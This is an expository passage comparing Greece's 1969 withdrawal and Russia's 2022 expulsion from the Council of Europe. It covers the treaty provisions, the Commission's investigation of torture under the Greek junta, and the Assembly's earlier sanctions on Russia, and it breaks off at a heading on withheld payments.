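# Removing a Member State: Greece's 1969 Exit and Russia's 2022 Expulsion from the Council of Europe

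## The Council of Europe, its human-rights court and the two departures

The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation of 46 states, based in Strasbourg and separate from the European Union. Ten western European governments founded it in 1949. To join, a state must accept the rule of law and human rights. In practice it must also join the European Convention on Human Rights (the Convention), a 1950 treaty that lets people take a government before an international court.

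Two states have left the Council of Europe, both after seriously breaching the conditions of membership. Greece gave notice in December 1969, when its military government was about to lose a vote on its place in the organisation. The other members expelled Russia in March 2022, three weeks after it invaded Ukraine.

Both times, the remaining governments had to weigh the organisation's credibility against the protection of people in the country that might leave. An organisation that demands democracy and human rights loses credibility if it keeps a member that has abandoned them. But only members can be party to the Convention, so removing a state also ends its people's protection under it, when their own courts are unlikely to protect them much. On the day Russia's duties under the Convention ended, 17,450 applications against it were pending before the Court, according to the Council of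 Europe's *Russia ceases to be party to the European Convention on Human Rights* (2022). The Court could still rule on events up to that day, but not on anything the Russian state did afterwards. People who design international institutions for AI might study these cases because such an institution could one day have to decide whether to remove a rule-breaking state that hosts leading AI developers, and so lose whatever influence its rules had over them.

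### The two political bodies

Governments run the organisation through the Committee of Ministers, where every member state has one seat and one vote. Foreign ministers hold the seats and may send deputies. The Committee normally meets in private. It invites states to join, and only it can expel a member.

National parliaments send delegations to the second body, the Parliamentary Assembly, known in 1969 as the Consultative Assembly. Delegations today range from two seats for Monaco to 18 for the largest states. The Assembly debates in public and sends recommendations to the Committee, which must consider but need not follow them. Its one formal role in a removal comes from a 1951 resolution, which the Council of Europe prints with its annotated edition of the founding treaty. Under that resolution, the Committee must consult the Assembly before inviting a member to withdraw.

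The Council of Europe's parliamentarians acted on Greece before its governments did. CVCE's *Exclusion and withdrawal. The example of Greece*, a dated list of official texts from an archive on European integration, begins in January 1968, when the Assembly resolved to recommend suspension or expulsion by the spring of 1969 unless Greece had restored an acceptable parliamentary democracy. In January 1969 the Assembly called on the Committee to act. The governments did not reach the point of a vote until December.

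No single member has a veto over a removal. The Committee's resolutions ordinarily need two-thirds of the votes cast, and those votes must also be a majority of all the seats. With every member voting, that meant 12 of 18 votes in 1969 and 32 of 47 in 2022. The Committee can decide, by the same majority, that a question is important enough to need unanimity, but it does not have to do so for an expulsion.

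### Two kinds of complaint

The Convention has its own complaints system, which accepts two kinds of case. A person, a group of individuals or a non-governmental organisation claiming to be the victim of a violation can file an individual application. A government can bring an inter-state case against another government. It need not show that it or any of its citizens suffered harm, and it may allege any breach of the treaty, so it can challenge a whole pattern of repression.

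The distinction between inter-state cases and individual applications mattered more in 1969 than it does now. Under the original text of the Convention, as printed in the United Nations Treaty Series (1955), a state could bring a case against any other party, but individuals could apply only against states that had made a separate declaration accepting such applications. Greece had not made one, so a Greek prisoner whom the police had tortured could not complain to Strasbourg. The case against the military government existed only because Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands brought it.

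Governments seldom bring human-rights cases against each other, since doing so can strain diplomatic relations. Greece itself had brought a case against the United Kingdom in 1956 over British rule in Cyprus. Cowell (2025) notes in *Council of Europe Expulsion and the European Convention on Human Rights* that British officials responded by discussing whether to leave the Convention, the first time any state had considered it.

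### The path of a complaint in 1969

The European Commission of Human Rights (the Commission), the European Court of Human Rights (the Court) and the Committee of Ministers shared the work of handling complaints. Every complaint went first to the Commission, whose part-time members, one for each state party, served in a personal capacity. They checked that the complainant had tried all the remedies available at home and had applied to the Commission within six months of the final domestic decision. If they accepted the complaint, a group of seven examined the facts, with an investigation if necessary, and tried to broker a friendly settlement. If that failed, the Commission wrote a report giving its non-binding opinion on whether the state had broken the Convention. It sent the report to the Committee of Ministers and to the states concerned, which could not publish it.

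The Commission or a government involved in the case then had three months to refer it to the Court, but only if the accused state had accepted the Court's jurisdiction or agreed to it for that one case. The victim could not refer it. If the case did not go to the Court, the Committee of Ministers, which represented the member states' foreign ministries, decided by two-thirds of all its members whether there had been a violation. If it found one, it set a deadline for the state to put it right. If the state missed the deadline, the Committee decided what should follow and published the report.

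Greece had not accepted the Court's jurisdiction either, so the Committee of Ministers decided its case. The Committee ruled against Greece on 15 April 1970, four months after Greece gave notice that it was leaving.

This arrangement was a compromise. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to Protocol No. 11* (1994) records considerable opposition to having a court at all when governments negotiated the Convention, and a deep fear that frivolous or politically motivated complaints would swamp it. The negotiators therefore had the Commission screen complaints before they could reach the Court, and let each state choose whether to accept the Court's jurisdiction and individual applications.

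The compromise became unworkable as the number of cases grew. The Commission registered 404 applications in 1981 and 2,037 in 1993, by which time a case took more than five years on average to reach a final decision. Protocol No. 11, an amending treaty that took effect in November 1998, abolished the Commission, made the Court permanent and ended the Committee's power to decide whether a violation had occurred.

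### The path of a complaint in 2022

In early 2022, a Russian with a grievance could apply directly to the Court without Moscow's permission, but had to try the Russian courts first. The time limit for applying after their final decision fell from six months to four on 1 February 2022, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *European Convention on Human Rights*.

The Council of Europe's *Human Rights (Convention)* (1950), as amended, sets out how the Court handled applications. A single judge, never the one elected for the accused state, could reject an application that plainly failed. Three judges could decide a case by unanimous vote if the law on it was already settled. Inter-state cases and all other remaining cases went to a Chamber of seven judges, and the most serious questions could go on to a Grand Chamber of 17. The Court could also strike out an application, removing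 it from the list without deciding whether anyone's rights were violated, for example if the applicant had lost interest or the parties had resolved the matter. However, it had to continue if respect for human rights required it.

A final judgment binds the state that is party to the case. The Court may award just satisfaction, which is money for the victim. The Committee of Ministers then checks that the state has paid and has taken general measures, meaning changes in law or practice to stop the same violation from happening again. If a state refuses to comply, two-thirds of the Committee can ask the Court to rule on whether the state has failed in its duty. If the Court finds that it has, the case returns to the Committee "for consideration of the measures to be taken", but the Convention does not list any. A government willing to ignore judgments therefore has little to fear from the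 Convention itself. The heavier sanctions are in the organisation's founding treaty, and they all concern membership.

### What the treaties provide for leaving

Article 3 of the Statute of the Council of Europe (1949), the founding treaty, sets the conditions of membership. Every member must accept the rule of law and the enjoyment of human rights by everyone within its jurisdiction, and must collaborate "sincerely and effectively" in pursuing the organisation's aims. Democracy does not appear in the article, though the preamble describes individual freedom, political liberty and the rule of law as the basis of democracy.

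Article 7 allows a member to withdraw by notifying the Secretary General, the organisation's chief official, without giving a reason. Notice given in the first nine months of the financial year takes effect at the end of that year, and notice given in the last three months takes effect at the end of the next. Greece gave notice on 12 December 1969 and so remained a member until 31 December 1970. Russia's notice of 15 March 2022 would have taken effect on 31 December 2022.

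Article 8 covers members that have "seriously violated" Article 3, and it works in stages:

1. The Committee of Ministers may suspend the member's rights of representation.
2. It may request the member to withdraw under Article 7.
3. If the member does not comply, the Committee may decide that it has ceased to be a member, from whatever date the Committee chooses. This is expulsion, although the Statute does not use the word.

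A suspended state loses its say in the Council of Europe but keeps all its duties as a member. When the Committee suspended Russia on 25 February 2022, Russian representatives lost their places in the Committee and the Assembly. The Court carried on as before. The Moscow Times' *Council of Europe Suspends Russia Over Ukraine Invasion* (2022) reported that the Russian judge stayed on and that applications against Russia would still go forward.

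Every stage of Article 8 is optional, and the Statute does not define a serious violation. Cowell found that neither the drafting nor later practice offers much clarity on the definition. The Council took no action under the article over the Turkish invasion of Cyprus in 1974, the Turkish coup of 1980, the war in Chechnya in 2000 or the war in Georgia in 2008. Governments have generally preferred to keep an offending member inside, which makes the two exits exceptional.

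The Convention has a separate exit clause, which was Article 65 in 1969 and has been Article 58 since the 1998 reform, with the substance unchanged. A state may denounce the Convention, or formally withdraw from it, after being a party for five years and with six months' notice. It remains answerable for anything it did before the denunciation took effect, and the Court can judge those acts but not later ones. Under the clause's third paragraph, a state that ceases to be a member of the Council of Europe also ceases to be a party to the Convention "under the same conditions".

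Cowell traces the Convention's withdrawal clause to a British proposal of 4 August 1950, which contained little more than a right to leave. Three days later the Committee of Ministers adopted a fuller version, which included time limits and linked being a party to the Convention to membership of the Council of Europe. The drafting records contain no discussion of how an expulsion would affect duties under the Convention, or of how judges would handle cases after a state left. Mantilla Blanco (2022), writing within three weeks of Russia's expulsion, argued that the clause was poorly matched to the Council's Statute and that the Court had chosen the wrong date for Russia to cease being a party to the Convention.

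In principle, a state can leave the Convention by denouncing it, withdrawing from the Council of Europe or being expelled from the Council. Cowell points out that denouncing the Convention alone would probably not work for long, because a member that did so could hardly claim to satisfy Article 3.

### The two departures side by side

The two treaties set different timetables for leaving, so each country spent about half a year bound by only one of them. Greece's duties under the Convention ended on 13 June 1970, but it stayed a member of the organisation until the end of December. Russia lost its membership on 16 March 2022 but remained bound by the Convention until 16 September. Russia's departure also affected far more people, and they had more to lose, because Russians had been bringing their own complaints since their country joined the Convention in 1998, whereas Greeks had never been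 able to do so.

| | Greece | Russia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government | Military junta, in power since the coup of April 1967 | Government of President Vladimir Putin |
| Trigger | Commission's findings of torture and arbitrary detention, followed by an imminent vote on membership | Full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 |
| Joined | 9 August 1949 | 28 February 1996 |
| Notice of withdrawal | 12 December 1969 | 15 March 2022 |
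| Membership ended | 31 December 1970 | 16 March 2022 |
| Convention duties ended | 13 June 1970 | 16 September 2022 |
| Population at exit | Just under 9 million | About 145 million |
| Form of exit | Withdrawal (Article 7) | Expulsion (Article 8), a day after its own notice |
| Could individuals complain? | No, only other states could | Yes, directly to the Court |
| Present status | Member again since 28 November 1974 | Outside the organisation and the Convention |

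## Proving that a member has broken the membership conditions

Suspension and expulsion both depend on a serious violation of Article 3 of the Statute, but the Statute has no rules on who should establish the facts, how strong the evidence must be or how long the process may take. In the Greek case the Commission spent more than two years investigating much as a court would, while the Assembly ran a shorter political inquiry. Nobody held an inquiry before the Committee expelled Russia, whose army had openly invaded Ukraine.

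### A case built on published decrees

On 21 April 1967, five weeks before a parliamentary election, right-wing army officers seized power in Greece, claiming to be saving it from communism. They cancelled the election, banned party politics, censored the press and arrested more than 6,000 people. Royal Decree No. 280, dated the same day, suspended ten articles of the constitution, including the guarantees against arrest without a warrant and against press censorship.

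The new military government, or junta, itself reported much of this to Strasbourg. On 3 May it notified the Secretary General of the articles it had suspended. It did so under Article 15 of the Convention, which allows a government to set aside some rights in an emergency. It disclosed more in later letters. In one from April 1968, it said it had deported 6,848 "communists" within Greece and that 2,437 were still in detention. The European Commission of Human Rights (1968) reproduced this letter in a ruling on whether to admit further complaints. The government's own papers were therefore enough to show that Greeks had lost the right to vote, or to a court hearing before detention.

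In June 1967 the Assembly asked member governments to take Greece to the Commission. Denmark, Norway and Sweden filed identical applications on 20 September, and the Netherlands followed a week later. Public opinion in the Nordic countries was hostile to the junta and their governments felt a moral duty to act, though none of the four applicants had a national interest at stake. Belgium, Luxembourg and Iceland declared their support, which had no legal effect. Britain declined to declare support, saying that arraigning Greece would not be helpful.

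The four governments alleged breaches of eight articles of the Convention, covering liberty, fair trial, free expression and related rights. *The Greek Case*, by the European Commission of Human Rights, records that they relied heavily on official acts such as the decrees, the cancelled election and an army order of June 1967 restricting expression. Greece replied that its government was revolutionary and that the Commission had no competence to review the acts by which such a government kept itself in power. The Commission rejected this argument and accepted the case on 24 January 1968.

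### The torture complaint

Torture was harder to prove, because the junta denied it. In September 1967 it assured the Secretary General that nobody in Greece had been tortured since the coup. Two months later the lawyer Cedric Thornberry wrote in *The Guardian* that torture appeared to be common practice there. In January 1968 Amnesty International published a report by two lawyers who had travelled to Greece and listed 32 people who said they had been tortured.

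On 25 March 1968 the three Nordic governments added torture to their case, along with complaints about elections, property and retroactive punishment. Article 15 does not allow a government to set aside the ban on torture, even in an emergency, so the junta could no longer defend itself by citing the danger to the nation and had to contest the facts.

The evidence at this stage was mostly second-hand. Besides the Amnesty reports, the Nordic governments submitted newspaper articles, a Swedish television interview, a letter to *The Times* supposedly written by a doctor, and statements by eight former prisoners from the island of Leros. This was enough to justify an investigation but hardly enough to prove the allegations. The Netherlands took no position on the new allegations. Greeks had tried to boycott goods from the four countries bringing the case, and the Dutch government stopped taking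 an active part under pressure from its exporters.

Greece argued that the victims should have gone to the Greek courts first. The Nordic governments answered that this rule did not apply to an administrative practice, meaning abuse that officials repeat and their superiors tolerate. They added that the Greek courts could offer no real remedy. On 30 May, during the Commission's hearing on this question, the junta dismissed 30 senior judges and prosecutors. The Commission accepted the torture complaint the next day, and its final report cited the dismissals as evidence that Greek courts were not independent.

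In the spring of 1968, the investigators did not grant every Greek request for more time, contrary to some later accounts. The junta asked for two months to reply to the torture complaint, counted from the day it received a French translation, but the Commission's acting president kept the original deadline of 13 May. When the junta asked again three days before the deadline, the president allowed it two extra days and left the hearing date unchanged.

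### Witnesses in Strasbourg and Athens

The Sub-Commission that examined the facts heard the governments' arguments in September 1968 and began hearing witnesses in Strasbourg in the last week of November. The sessions were closed, but journalists often learned what had happened in them. The junta would not let hostile witnesses leave the country, so the Nordic governments looked for Greek exiles who could testify.

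The junta sent its own witnesses. According to Time's *Greece: Tales of Torture*, they included several former prisoners, who travelled under heavy guard with orders to deny having been tortured. Two of them escaped and took refuge with the Norwegian delegation. Both said that they had been tortured and that their families in Greece were under threat. One later testified, but the other returned to Athens without doing so and accused Jens Evensen, the head of the Norwegian delegation, of kidnapping him. Wanted posters for Evensen later appeared in Greece.

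The Convention obliged Greece to give the Sub-Commission "all necessary facilities" on its own territory. The Sub-Commission had planned to arrive in February 1969 but postponed the visit until March at the junta's request. From 10 to 20 March it heard witnesses in Athens without Greek officials or the Nordic governments' representatives in the room, because it feared that officials would intimidate the witnesses. It also inspected the security police headquarters in Bouboulinas Street, where many of the victims said they had been tortured. *Lessons Learned* (Benedek 2020) stresses that the Sub-Commission insisted on confronting the accused officers with their accusers.

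The junta allowed part of the Sub-Commission's investigation, but kept the investigators away from certain witnesses who had visible injuries and refused them access to Leros and Averoff Prison, both of which held political prisoners. The Sub-Commission broke off its visit. From then on it turned down every request for a delay, and the junta stopped filing the documents it owed. More victims had escaped from Greece by the summer, and several testified in June and July.

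Talks on a friendly settlement began in March 1969. The junta offered to let the International Committee of the Red Cross make unannounced visits to prisons. The Nordic governments also wanted a date for free elections and refused to bargain over torture. The junta refused to name a date, and the talks failed. The Sub-Commission adopted its report on 4 October, and the full Commission adopted the final version on 5 November 1969.

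### What the Commission proved

The investigators heard 88 witnesses, 58 on torture and 30 on the alleged emergency, and collected more than 20,000 pages of proceedings. The final report ran to over 1,200 pages, more than 300 of them on torture. An annex named 213 alleged victims of torture or other ill-treatment, including five who were said to have died of it.

The Commission examined 30 of the 213 allegations. It applied the standard of proof it would have used for an individual application from each victim, and found 11 cases proved beyond reasonable doubt. According to one widely repeated breakdown, the Commission fully investigated 16 of the 30 cases and the junta blocked another 17. These add up to 33, so at least one of the two figures is wrong, but the totals of 30 and 11 do not depend on them.

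The Commission asked whether the abuse was repeated and whether officials tolerated it, because eleven victims alone would not show that a government had a policy of torture. The same methods recurred, above all *falanga*, the beating of the soles of the feet. Victims had complained to the authorities, who had neither investigated nor punished anyone. The Commission therefore concluded that the Greek state practised torture systematically, the first such finding about a government by an international human-rights body.

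Under this reasoning, the junta could prevent proof of an individual case by hiding prisoners, but it could not undo a pattern that other cases had already established.

The Council of Europe's *Resolution DH (70) 1 of the Committee of Ministers* (1970) records that Greece had violated nine articles of the Convention and the right to free elections in its First Protocol, a supplementary treaty. The Commission cleared Greece of two charges, on retroactive punishment and on property. Both concerned a constitutional act that allowed the junta to strip Greeks abroad of their citizenship and confiscate their property.

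### Why the emergency defence failed

Article 15 sets four conditions. There must be a war or another public emergency "threatening the life of the nation". The measures must go no further than the situation strictly requires, and they must be compatible with the state's other duties under international law. The government must also keep the Secretary General fully informed of the measures and the reasons for them.

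The junta first failed to meet the last condition. In its letter of May 1967, it described internal dangers in a single phrase, and it gave no proper reasons until 19 September, almost five months after the coup. The Commission considered that delay too long.

Most of the argument was about whether an emergency had existed. The junta described a communist threat, a breakdown of constitutional government and a collapse of public order. It cited strikes, a street battle in Athens on 12 April 1967 in which 200 people were injured, and a supposed plan to seize public buildings in Salonica during an opposition rally later that month. Greece could also draw on the case it had brought against Britain over Cyprus in 1956, in which the Commission gave considerable weight to the British government's own judgement that there was an emergency. The junta claimed the same latitude.

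The Commission allowed it much less and put the burden of proof on the government. It found that Greek communists had given up trying to take power by force and lacked the means to do so. The army had crushed all opposition within days of the coup, which would have been unlikely if a movement had been on the verge of revolution. The party that the junta accused of acting as a communist front had won 24.4% of the vote in 1958 but only 11.8% in 1964, according to a witness whom the Nordic governments quoted. The government also had full access to its own police and intelligence files but produced very little evidence of a planned uprising, which the Commission took as a sign that there had not been one.

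The strikes and demonstrations in Greece were no worse than in other European countries, and the Commission thought the May election would have calmed the situation. Bombs went off after the coup, but the police could deal with them by normal means.

Ten members of the Commission rejected the emergency defence and five dissented. Some dissenters believed that the coup had averted a real danger, and others that a revolutionary government was entitled to more freedom under Article 15. The legal scholars Alexandre Kiss and Phédon Végléris later argued that some of the dissents were really abstentions, which the Commission's rules did not permit. Végléris had testified in the case, so he was not neutral. Even if some dissents were abstentions, a third of the members did not accept the majority's view of the emergency after two years of evidence. The finding of torture did not depend on the emergency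 defence, which concerned only the rights that a government may set aside in a crisis.

### Van der Stoel's inquiry

The Commission had to decide whether Greece had violated the Convention. The Assembly had appointed a rapporteur to examine the separate question of whether Greece still met the Statute's conditions of membership. The second rapporteur, the Dutch social democrat Max van der Stoel, visited Greece three times in 1968. The junta then accused him of bias and, as Benedek recounts, declared him *persona non grata*, barring him from returning.

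Van der Stoel had far less to prove than the Commission. Greece had no elected parliament, so it could not send a delegation to the Assembly. It also had no functioning rule of law and no secure freedoms. He compared it with Spain and Portugal, two dictatorships the Council of Europe had refused to admit, and concluded that Greece "undeniably" failed to meet the conditions in Article 3 of the Statute. He also gathered evidence of abuse. According to *Suspension of Greece's Membership in the Council of Europe in 1969* (Martseljak and Martseljak, 2026), he was among the first politicians to present convincing proof of systematic torture.

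Van der Stoel presented his report on 30 January 1969, nine months before the Commission finished, and could do so in public because no confidentiality rule bound him. The Assembly adopted Recommendation 547 the same day, by 92 votes to 11 with 20 abstentions. The recommendation, reproduced in the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe's *Situation in Greece* (1969), condemned "in the strongest terms" the refusal to let him back into Greece, and declared the country in serious breach of the membership conditions.

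It is less clear what the Assembly wanted done about this. According to the CVCE archive's summary of the Council of Europe (1969) text, Greece "should consider its withdrawal" and the Committee of Ministers should take the appropriate measures under Article 8. Historians usually describe this as a call for expulsion, which van der Stoel had proposed. But Article 8 also provides for suspension, and the British minister Lord Chalfont told the House of Lords that the Assembly had called for neither.

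The Committee of Ministers considered Recommendation 547 on 6 May 1969 and put off a decision. Hansard (1969), the record of the British Parliament, summarises its resolution, which passed by 13 votes to two with three abstentions. The ministers associated themselves closely with the recommendation and forwarded it to Athens. They hoped to have the Commission's report as soon as possible and said they were ready to decide at their next meeting, in December. A week later, according to Hansard, Lord Brockway asked why they needed to wait for the Commission when the junta was already violating Article 3 of the Statute. They did not legally need to wait, because Article 8 does not require a finding under the Convention and a majority of the ministers had just endorsed a document that declared the breach serious.

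The reasons for waiting were more likely political. Britain, France and West Germany wanted to keep Greece in NATO, and the United States lobbied for Greece to stay in the Council of Europe. With an investigation under way, their governments could answer critics at home without breaking with the junta.

### The leak

The Commission sent its report to the Committee of Ministers on 18 November 1969. The Committee could not vote on the findings until the three months for a referral to the Court had passed. The ministers were due to decide on Greece's membership on 12 December, so the evidence they had supposedly been waiting for came too late for them to discuss formally. The report was also still confidential. In *Publication of the report of the Commission of Human Rights on Greece* (1969), the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe showed its concern about this by instructing its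 legal committee to keep the question of publication under review.

Somebody leaked the report almost immediately. *The Sunday Times* and *Le Monde* printed extracts before the end of November, and newspapers across Europe reported that torture was official policy in Greece. On 7 December the junta declared the report "null and void" and accused the Commission of leaking it to influence the vote. The Commission's secretariat denied this. James Becket, one of the two Amnesty lawyers, wrote that well-informed sources traced the leak to Greeks resisting the regime.

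In early December the British prime minister, Harold Wilson, indicated that Britain would vote against Greece. The leak's influence on this decision is uncertain, because public opinion had been turning against the junta for two years and Britain had already supported the resolution in May. But the leak made Greece much harder for any minister to defend. When the Greek foreign minister spoke on 12 December, the other ministers had copies of the report in front of them.

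The leak also gave the junta a procedural grievance, which it combined with an attack on the evidence. The Press' *Greece Denounced For Torture* (1970) quotes a statement from Athens that the Commission had worked in a "forced and hasty fashion" and had not verified what witnesses told it. The charge about verification was weak, because the Commission had demanded corroboration, given the junta repeated chances to rebut the testimony and considered whether the torture stories might be part of a plot to discredit the regime. It had also relied on direct evidence and had not cited the findings of van der Stoel or the Red Cross, so two inquiries had reached compatible conclusions separately.

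### An invasion as proof

Russia's invasion of Ukraine began on 24 February 2022, after President Putin announced a "special military operation" on television. The Committee of Ministers suspended Russia the next day and expelled it 20 days after the invasion began. In Greece's case, 966 days passed between the coup and the Committee's meeting of 12 December 1969.

Russia claimed to be acting lawfully in self-defence, but did not deny that its forces were in Ukraine. The Committee therefore had no disputed event to investigate. It only had to judge whether attacking another member was compatible with the duties in Article 3 of the Statute, which foreign ministers could do without hearing witnesses.

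The method of proof can save less time than this comparison suggests. Greece's breach was also largely open. The decree suspending the constitution was public from the first day, and the governments could have acted on it under Article 8 in 1967. Open breaches have not always led to a quick response, as the Council of Europe's inaction over Cyprus and Georgia showed. The member governments agreed on what to do in 2022, but they did not in 1967, and agreement formed slowly during the years of the investigation.

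The Committee could treat the invasion itself as proof that Russia had attacked another member, but that method could not have proved secret torture. In the Greek case, the Commission established what had happened to particular people in police custody and that the state was responsible, which it could not have learned from reading decrees. Its findings carried weight because the Greek government had been able to contest them and had won on two points. The Committee had no comparable record for Russia, whose lack of a right of reply became a legal objection to the expulsion.

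To produce that record, the part-time Commission spent almost all of its working time from 1968 on the Greek case. The governments that brought the case had to find exiles, gather evidence and put up with threats to their trade, and witnesses put themselves and their families at risk. Van der Stoel's inquiry needed only a rapporteur, a few visits and help from the Council of Europe's staff. It was enough to settle whether Greece met the membership conditions, but reluctant governments could set it aside more easily because it was the work of a politician who openly favoured expulsion.

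A long investigation also gives the accused government time to appear cooperative. On 20 May 1968, eight days before the hearing on the torture complaint, the junta told Strasbourg that it had lifted censorship from four Athens newspapers. On 27 May, the day before the hearing, it announced the same for four newspapers in Salonica. The foreign minister, Panagiotis Pipinelis, spent much of the next year and a half trying to persuade other governments that Greece was about to reform. Late in 1969 the junta threatened an economic boycott of countries that voted against it. Russia had less than three weeks to make similar efforts, but it still gave notice of withdrawal a day before its expulsion.

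The governments could have combined the two methods in 1967 by suspending Greece on the basis of its own decrees and leaving the Commission to investigate the torture, since a suspended member remains bound by the Convention. But the junta might then have left the Council of Europe at once, as it did when it faced a vote in 1969. The Commission could still have judged earlier abuses, but it would probably never have got into the security police headquarters on Bouboulinas Street.

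## Trying lesser sanctions on Russia, 1996 to 2021

Greece left before the Council of Europe could test whether a milder penalty would change its government's behaviour, but Russia was a member for 26 years, which gave the Council far more time to try. The Assembly twice suspended Russian parliamentarians' voting rights, over Chechnya and over Crimea, and both times restored them without getting what it had asked for. The difficulty began when the member governments admitted Russia before it met the conditions for membership, counting on bringing it up to standard afterwards.

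### Admission before readiness

Russia applied to join on 7 May 1992. The Statute allows the Committee of Ministers to invite any European state that it considers "able and willing" to meet the conditions in Article 3. Within seven weeks the ministers asked the Assembly for its opinion, adding that they all favoured Russian membership once Russia met the conditions. Kahn argues in *Russia, the Council of Europe, and the Rule of Law* that this message tilted the process towards admission from the start.

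Four lawyers from the Commission and the Court spent twelve days in Russia in 1994, questioning officials and inspecting prisons. They found that the press was much freer but that Russia did not meet the organisation's standards on democracy, the rule of law or human rights. That December President Boris Yeltsin launched a full-scale assault on Chechnya, a republic in southern Russia where separatists were fighting to break away. The Assembly suspended work on Russia's membership application in February 1995 and resumed it in September, after a peace agreement that it called "fragile".

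The war was still going on when the Assembly voted for Russia's admission on 25 January 1996, by 164 votes to 35 with 15 abstentions. The draft, printed in *Debates of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe* (1996), described Russia as "able and willing" to meet the conditions. In the final text, *Russia's request for membership of the Council of Europe* (1996), the Assembly called Russia "clearly willing" but expected it to be able only "in the near future". The Assembly therefore recommended admission without finding that Russia met the Statute's test.

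In exchange, Russia accepted 25 commitments. It promised to halt executions at once, ratify the Convention within a year, withdraw its troops from Moldova and settle disputes with its neighbours peacefully. Two weeks after the vote, the Committee of Ministers declared that Russia complied with the conditions of membership.

### The case for letting Russia in

Daniel Tarschys, then Secretary General, called the policy "better include than exclude". Brummer (2024) explains in *The Council of Europe, Russia, and the future of European cooperation* that the policy was based on the assumption that the organisation could influence a member more than an outsider. David Atkinson, one of the Assembly's three rapporteurs on the application, told the House of Commons that admission would be a political judgment, made knowing that Russia had not met the standards but was more likely to meet them as a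 member (Hansard, 1996).

Supporters of admission also had more immediate reasons. Communists and nationalists had done well in Russia's parliamentary elections in December 1995, and Yeltsin faced a presidential election in June. The nationalist leader Vladimir Zhirinovsky, who attended the debate as a guest, told the Assembly that a refusal would be a gift to his party. Yeltsin had warned the day before that a refusal would weaken Russia's democrats, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *RUSSIA CRITICIZED BUT ADMITTED TO COUNCIL OF EUROPE*. The British member Lord Finsberg said admission would be worthwhile if a single citizen in Astrakhan could take a case to Strasbourg.

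The organisation's own future was also a concern. De Lipkowski, a French member, feared that it would turn into "a human rights museum" as member states sought to join the European Union. Kahn adds that Russian officials had talked of a separate human-rights system for the former Soviet states, which would have competed with the one in Strasbourg.

Peter Leuprecht, the deputy Secretary General, resigned in protest at the decisions to admit Russia and Croatia. He called the policy "therapeutic admission" and argued that the organisation had the most leverage to get reforms from a state before it joined. He also thought the therapy could work only if the state consented to it. Some evidence supports his point about timing. In January 1995, with their application in trouble, Russia's leaders sent the Council a list of planned laws, many of which they later passed. But reform continued after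 admission, and a new code of criminal procedure in 2001 transferred decisions on pre-trial detention from prosecutors to judges.

The policy depended on the other members being ready to act if Russia broke its promises. De Lipkowski assured the doubters that they could always suspend Russia, "as we did with the colonels' regime in Greece", but Greece had withdrawn before the vote, and the Committee had never suspended anyone under Article 8. Governments were also not keen to police the 25 commitments. The British minister Baroness Chalker told the House of Lords that they would want to make "a broad political assessment" rather than a detailed one (Hansard, 1996). Britain also refused to guarantee the extra resources the Assembly had requested to cope with Russia's entry (Hansard, 1996).

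### Chechnya and the first loss of votes

The Assembly can penalise a delegation through its credentials, the papers that confirm who belongs to it. Delegations normally present them each January for the Assembly to ratify. If members object that a state has seriously violated the organisation's principles, the Assembly can turn the delegation away, as it did with Turkey's in 1981. Before 2019 it could also admit the delegation but deny it the right to vote.

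This power comes from the Assembly's own rules of procedure and affects only parliamentarians, so the government keeps its seat in the Committee of Ministers. Votes in the Assembly still matter, because the Assembly elects the Secretary General and the Court's judges.

Russia began a second war in Chechnya in 1999. An attempt to punish its delegation failed in January 2000, but in April the Assembly suspended the delegation's voting rights. It also urged the Committee to start suspending Russia itself under Article 8 unless there was immediate progress. The ministers refused, saying they saw "no need" to use Article 8. They argued that the organisation could help restore human rights in Chechnya only if Russia remained a member.

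No government brought an inter-state case over Chechnya, which the Assembly publicly regretted. By Brummer's count, Ukraine brought nine such cases against Russia, Georgia four and the Netherlands one. All three had grievances of their own, unlike the four governments that brought the Greek case. The Dutch case concerned Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17, which was shot down over eastern Ukraine in 2014 with many Dutch citizens on board.

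In January 2001, less than ten months after imposing the sanction, the Assembly declined to renew it. The war continued, and members were still gravely concerned about human rights in Chechnya, but they decided that the Russian delegation "deserves to be given another chance". They set up a joint working group with the Duma, the lower house of the Russian parliament. The second chance seems to have achieved little. The Council of Europe's anti-torture committee, which inspects places of detention, publishes a statement only when a state refuses to co-operate or improve. Four of the ten statements it had issued by the time Brummer wrote concerned Chechnya, and in the 2007 statement it reported that torture there was continuing.

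Membership also gave Russia some power over the institutions that were supposed to supervise it. Every other member had ratified the treaty change that introduced the Court's single-judge procedure, but Russia held it up for more than three years, until January 2010. Russian cases made up roughly a quarter of the Court's backlog at the time.

### Crimea and the empty seats

Russia annexed Crimea from Ukraine in March 2014. On 10 April the Assembly suspended the Russian delegation's votes, its places in the Assembly's leading bodies and its right to take part in election observation, all until the end of the year. The Assembly explained in *Reconsideration on substantive grounds of the previously ratified credentials* (2014) that it would not exclude the delegation altogether, because this would make dialogue impossible. But it reserved the right to do so if Russia did not reverse the annexation.

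The ministers again did not use Article 8. Many governments condemned the annexation when the Committee met in May, but they imposed no sanction for it.

The head of the Russian delegation, Alexei Pushkov, accused the Assembly of betraying its own principles, according to Panorama.am's *PACE excludes Russia from Assembly's administration for 2014* (2014). On 18 April the Duma resolved to stay away until the delegation regained all its rights. It did not break off all contact, and the Assembly's monitors visited Moscow that December. *Challenge, on substantive grounds, of the still unratified credentials* (Gale, 2019) describes what followed.

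In January 2015 the Assembly renewed the sanctions and also barred Russian members from writing its reports. The vote was 160 to 42 with 11 abstentions, according to the Kyiv Post's *PACE suspends Russian delegation's voting rights until April*. The Assembly offered to restore the delegation's votes in April if Russia made "marked and measurable progress", and said it would annul the delegation's credentials in June if Russia made no progress, in particular on withdrawing its troops from eastern Ukraine. The speaker of the Duma, Sergei Naryshkin, said Russia would stop taking part if it lost its rights again, according to The Moscow Times' *PACE Votes to Deprive Russia of Voting Rights, Again* (2015).

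Only Russia carried out its threat. In June the Assembly decided against annulling the credentials, as a sign of its commitment to dialogue. The Russians still stayed away for the rest of the year, and from January 2016 their parliament stopped presenting credentials. The sanctions then lapsed because there was no delegation to apply them to. The Assembly's monitors could no longer visit Russia, and the Assembly could not observe the 2016 parliamentary election or the 2018 presidential election.

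During the boycott, judges' terms expired and the Assembly elected their successors, so after a few years Russia had played no part in choosing most of the Court's judges. On that basis, Russian leaders began to question whether the Court's judgments were binding on them, as Glas (2019) recounts in *Russia left, threatened and won*.

### The withheld payments

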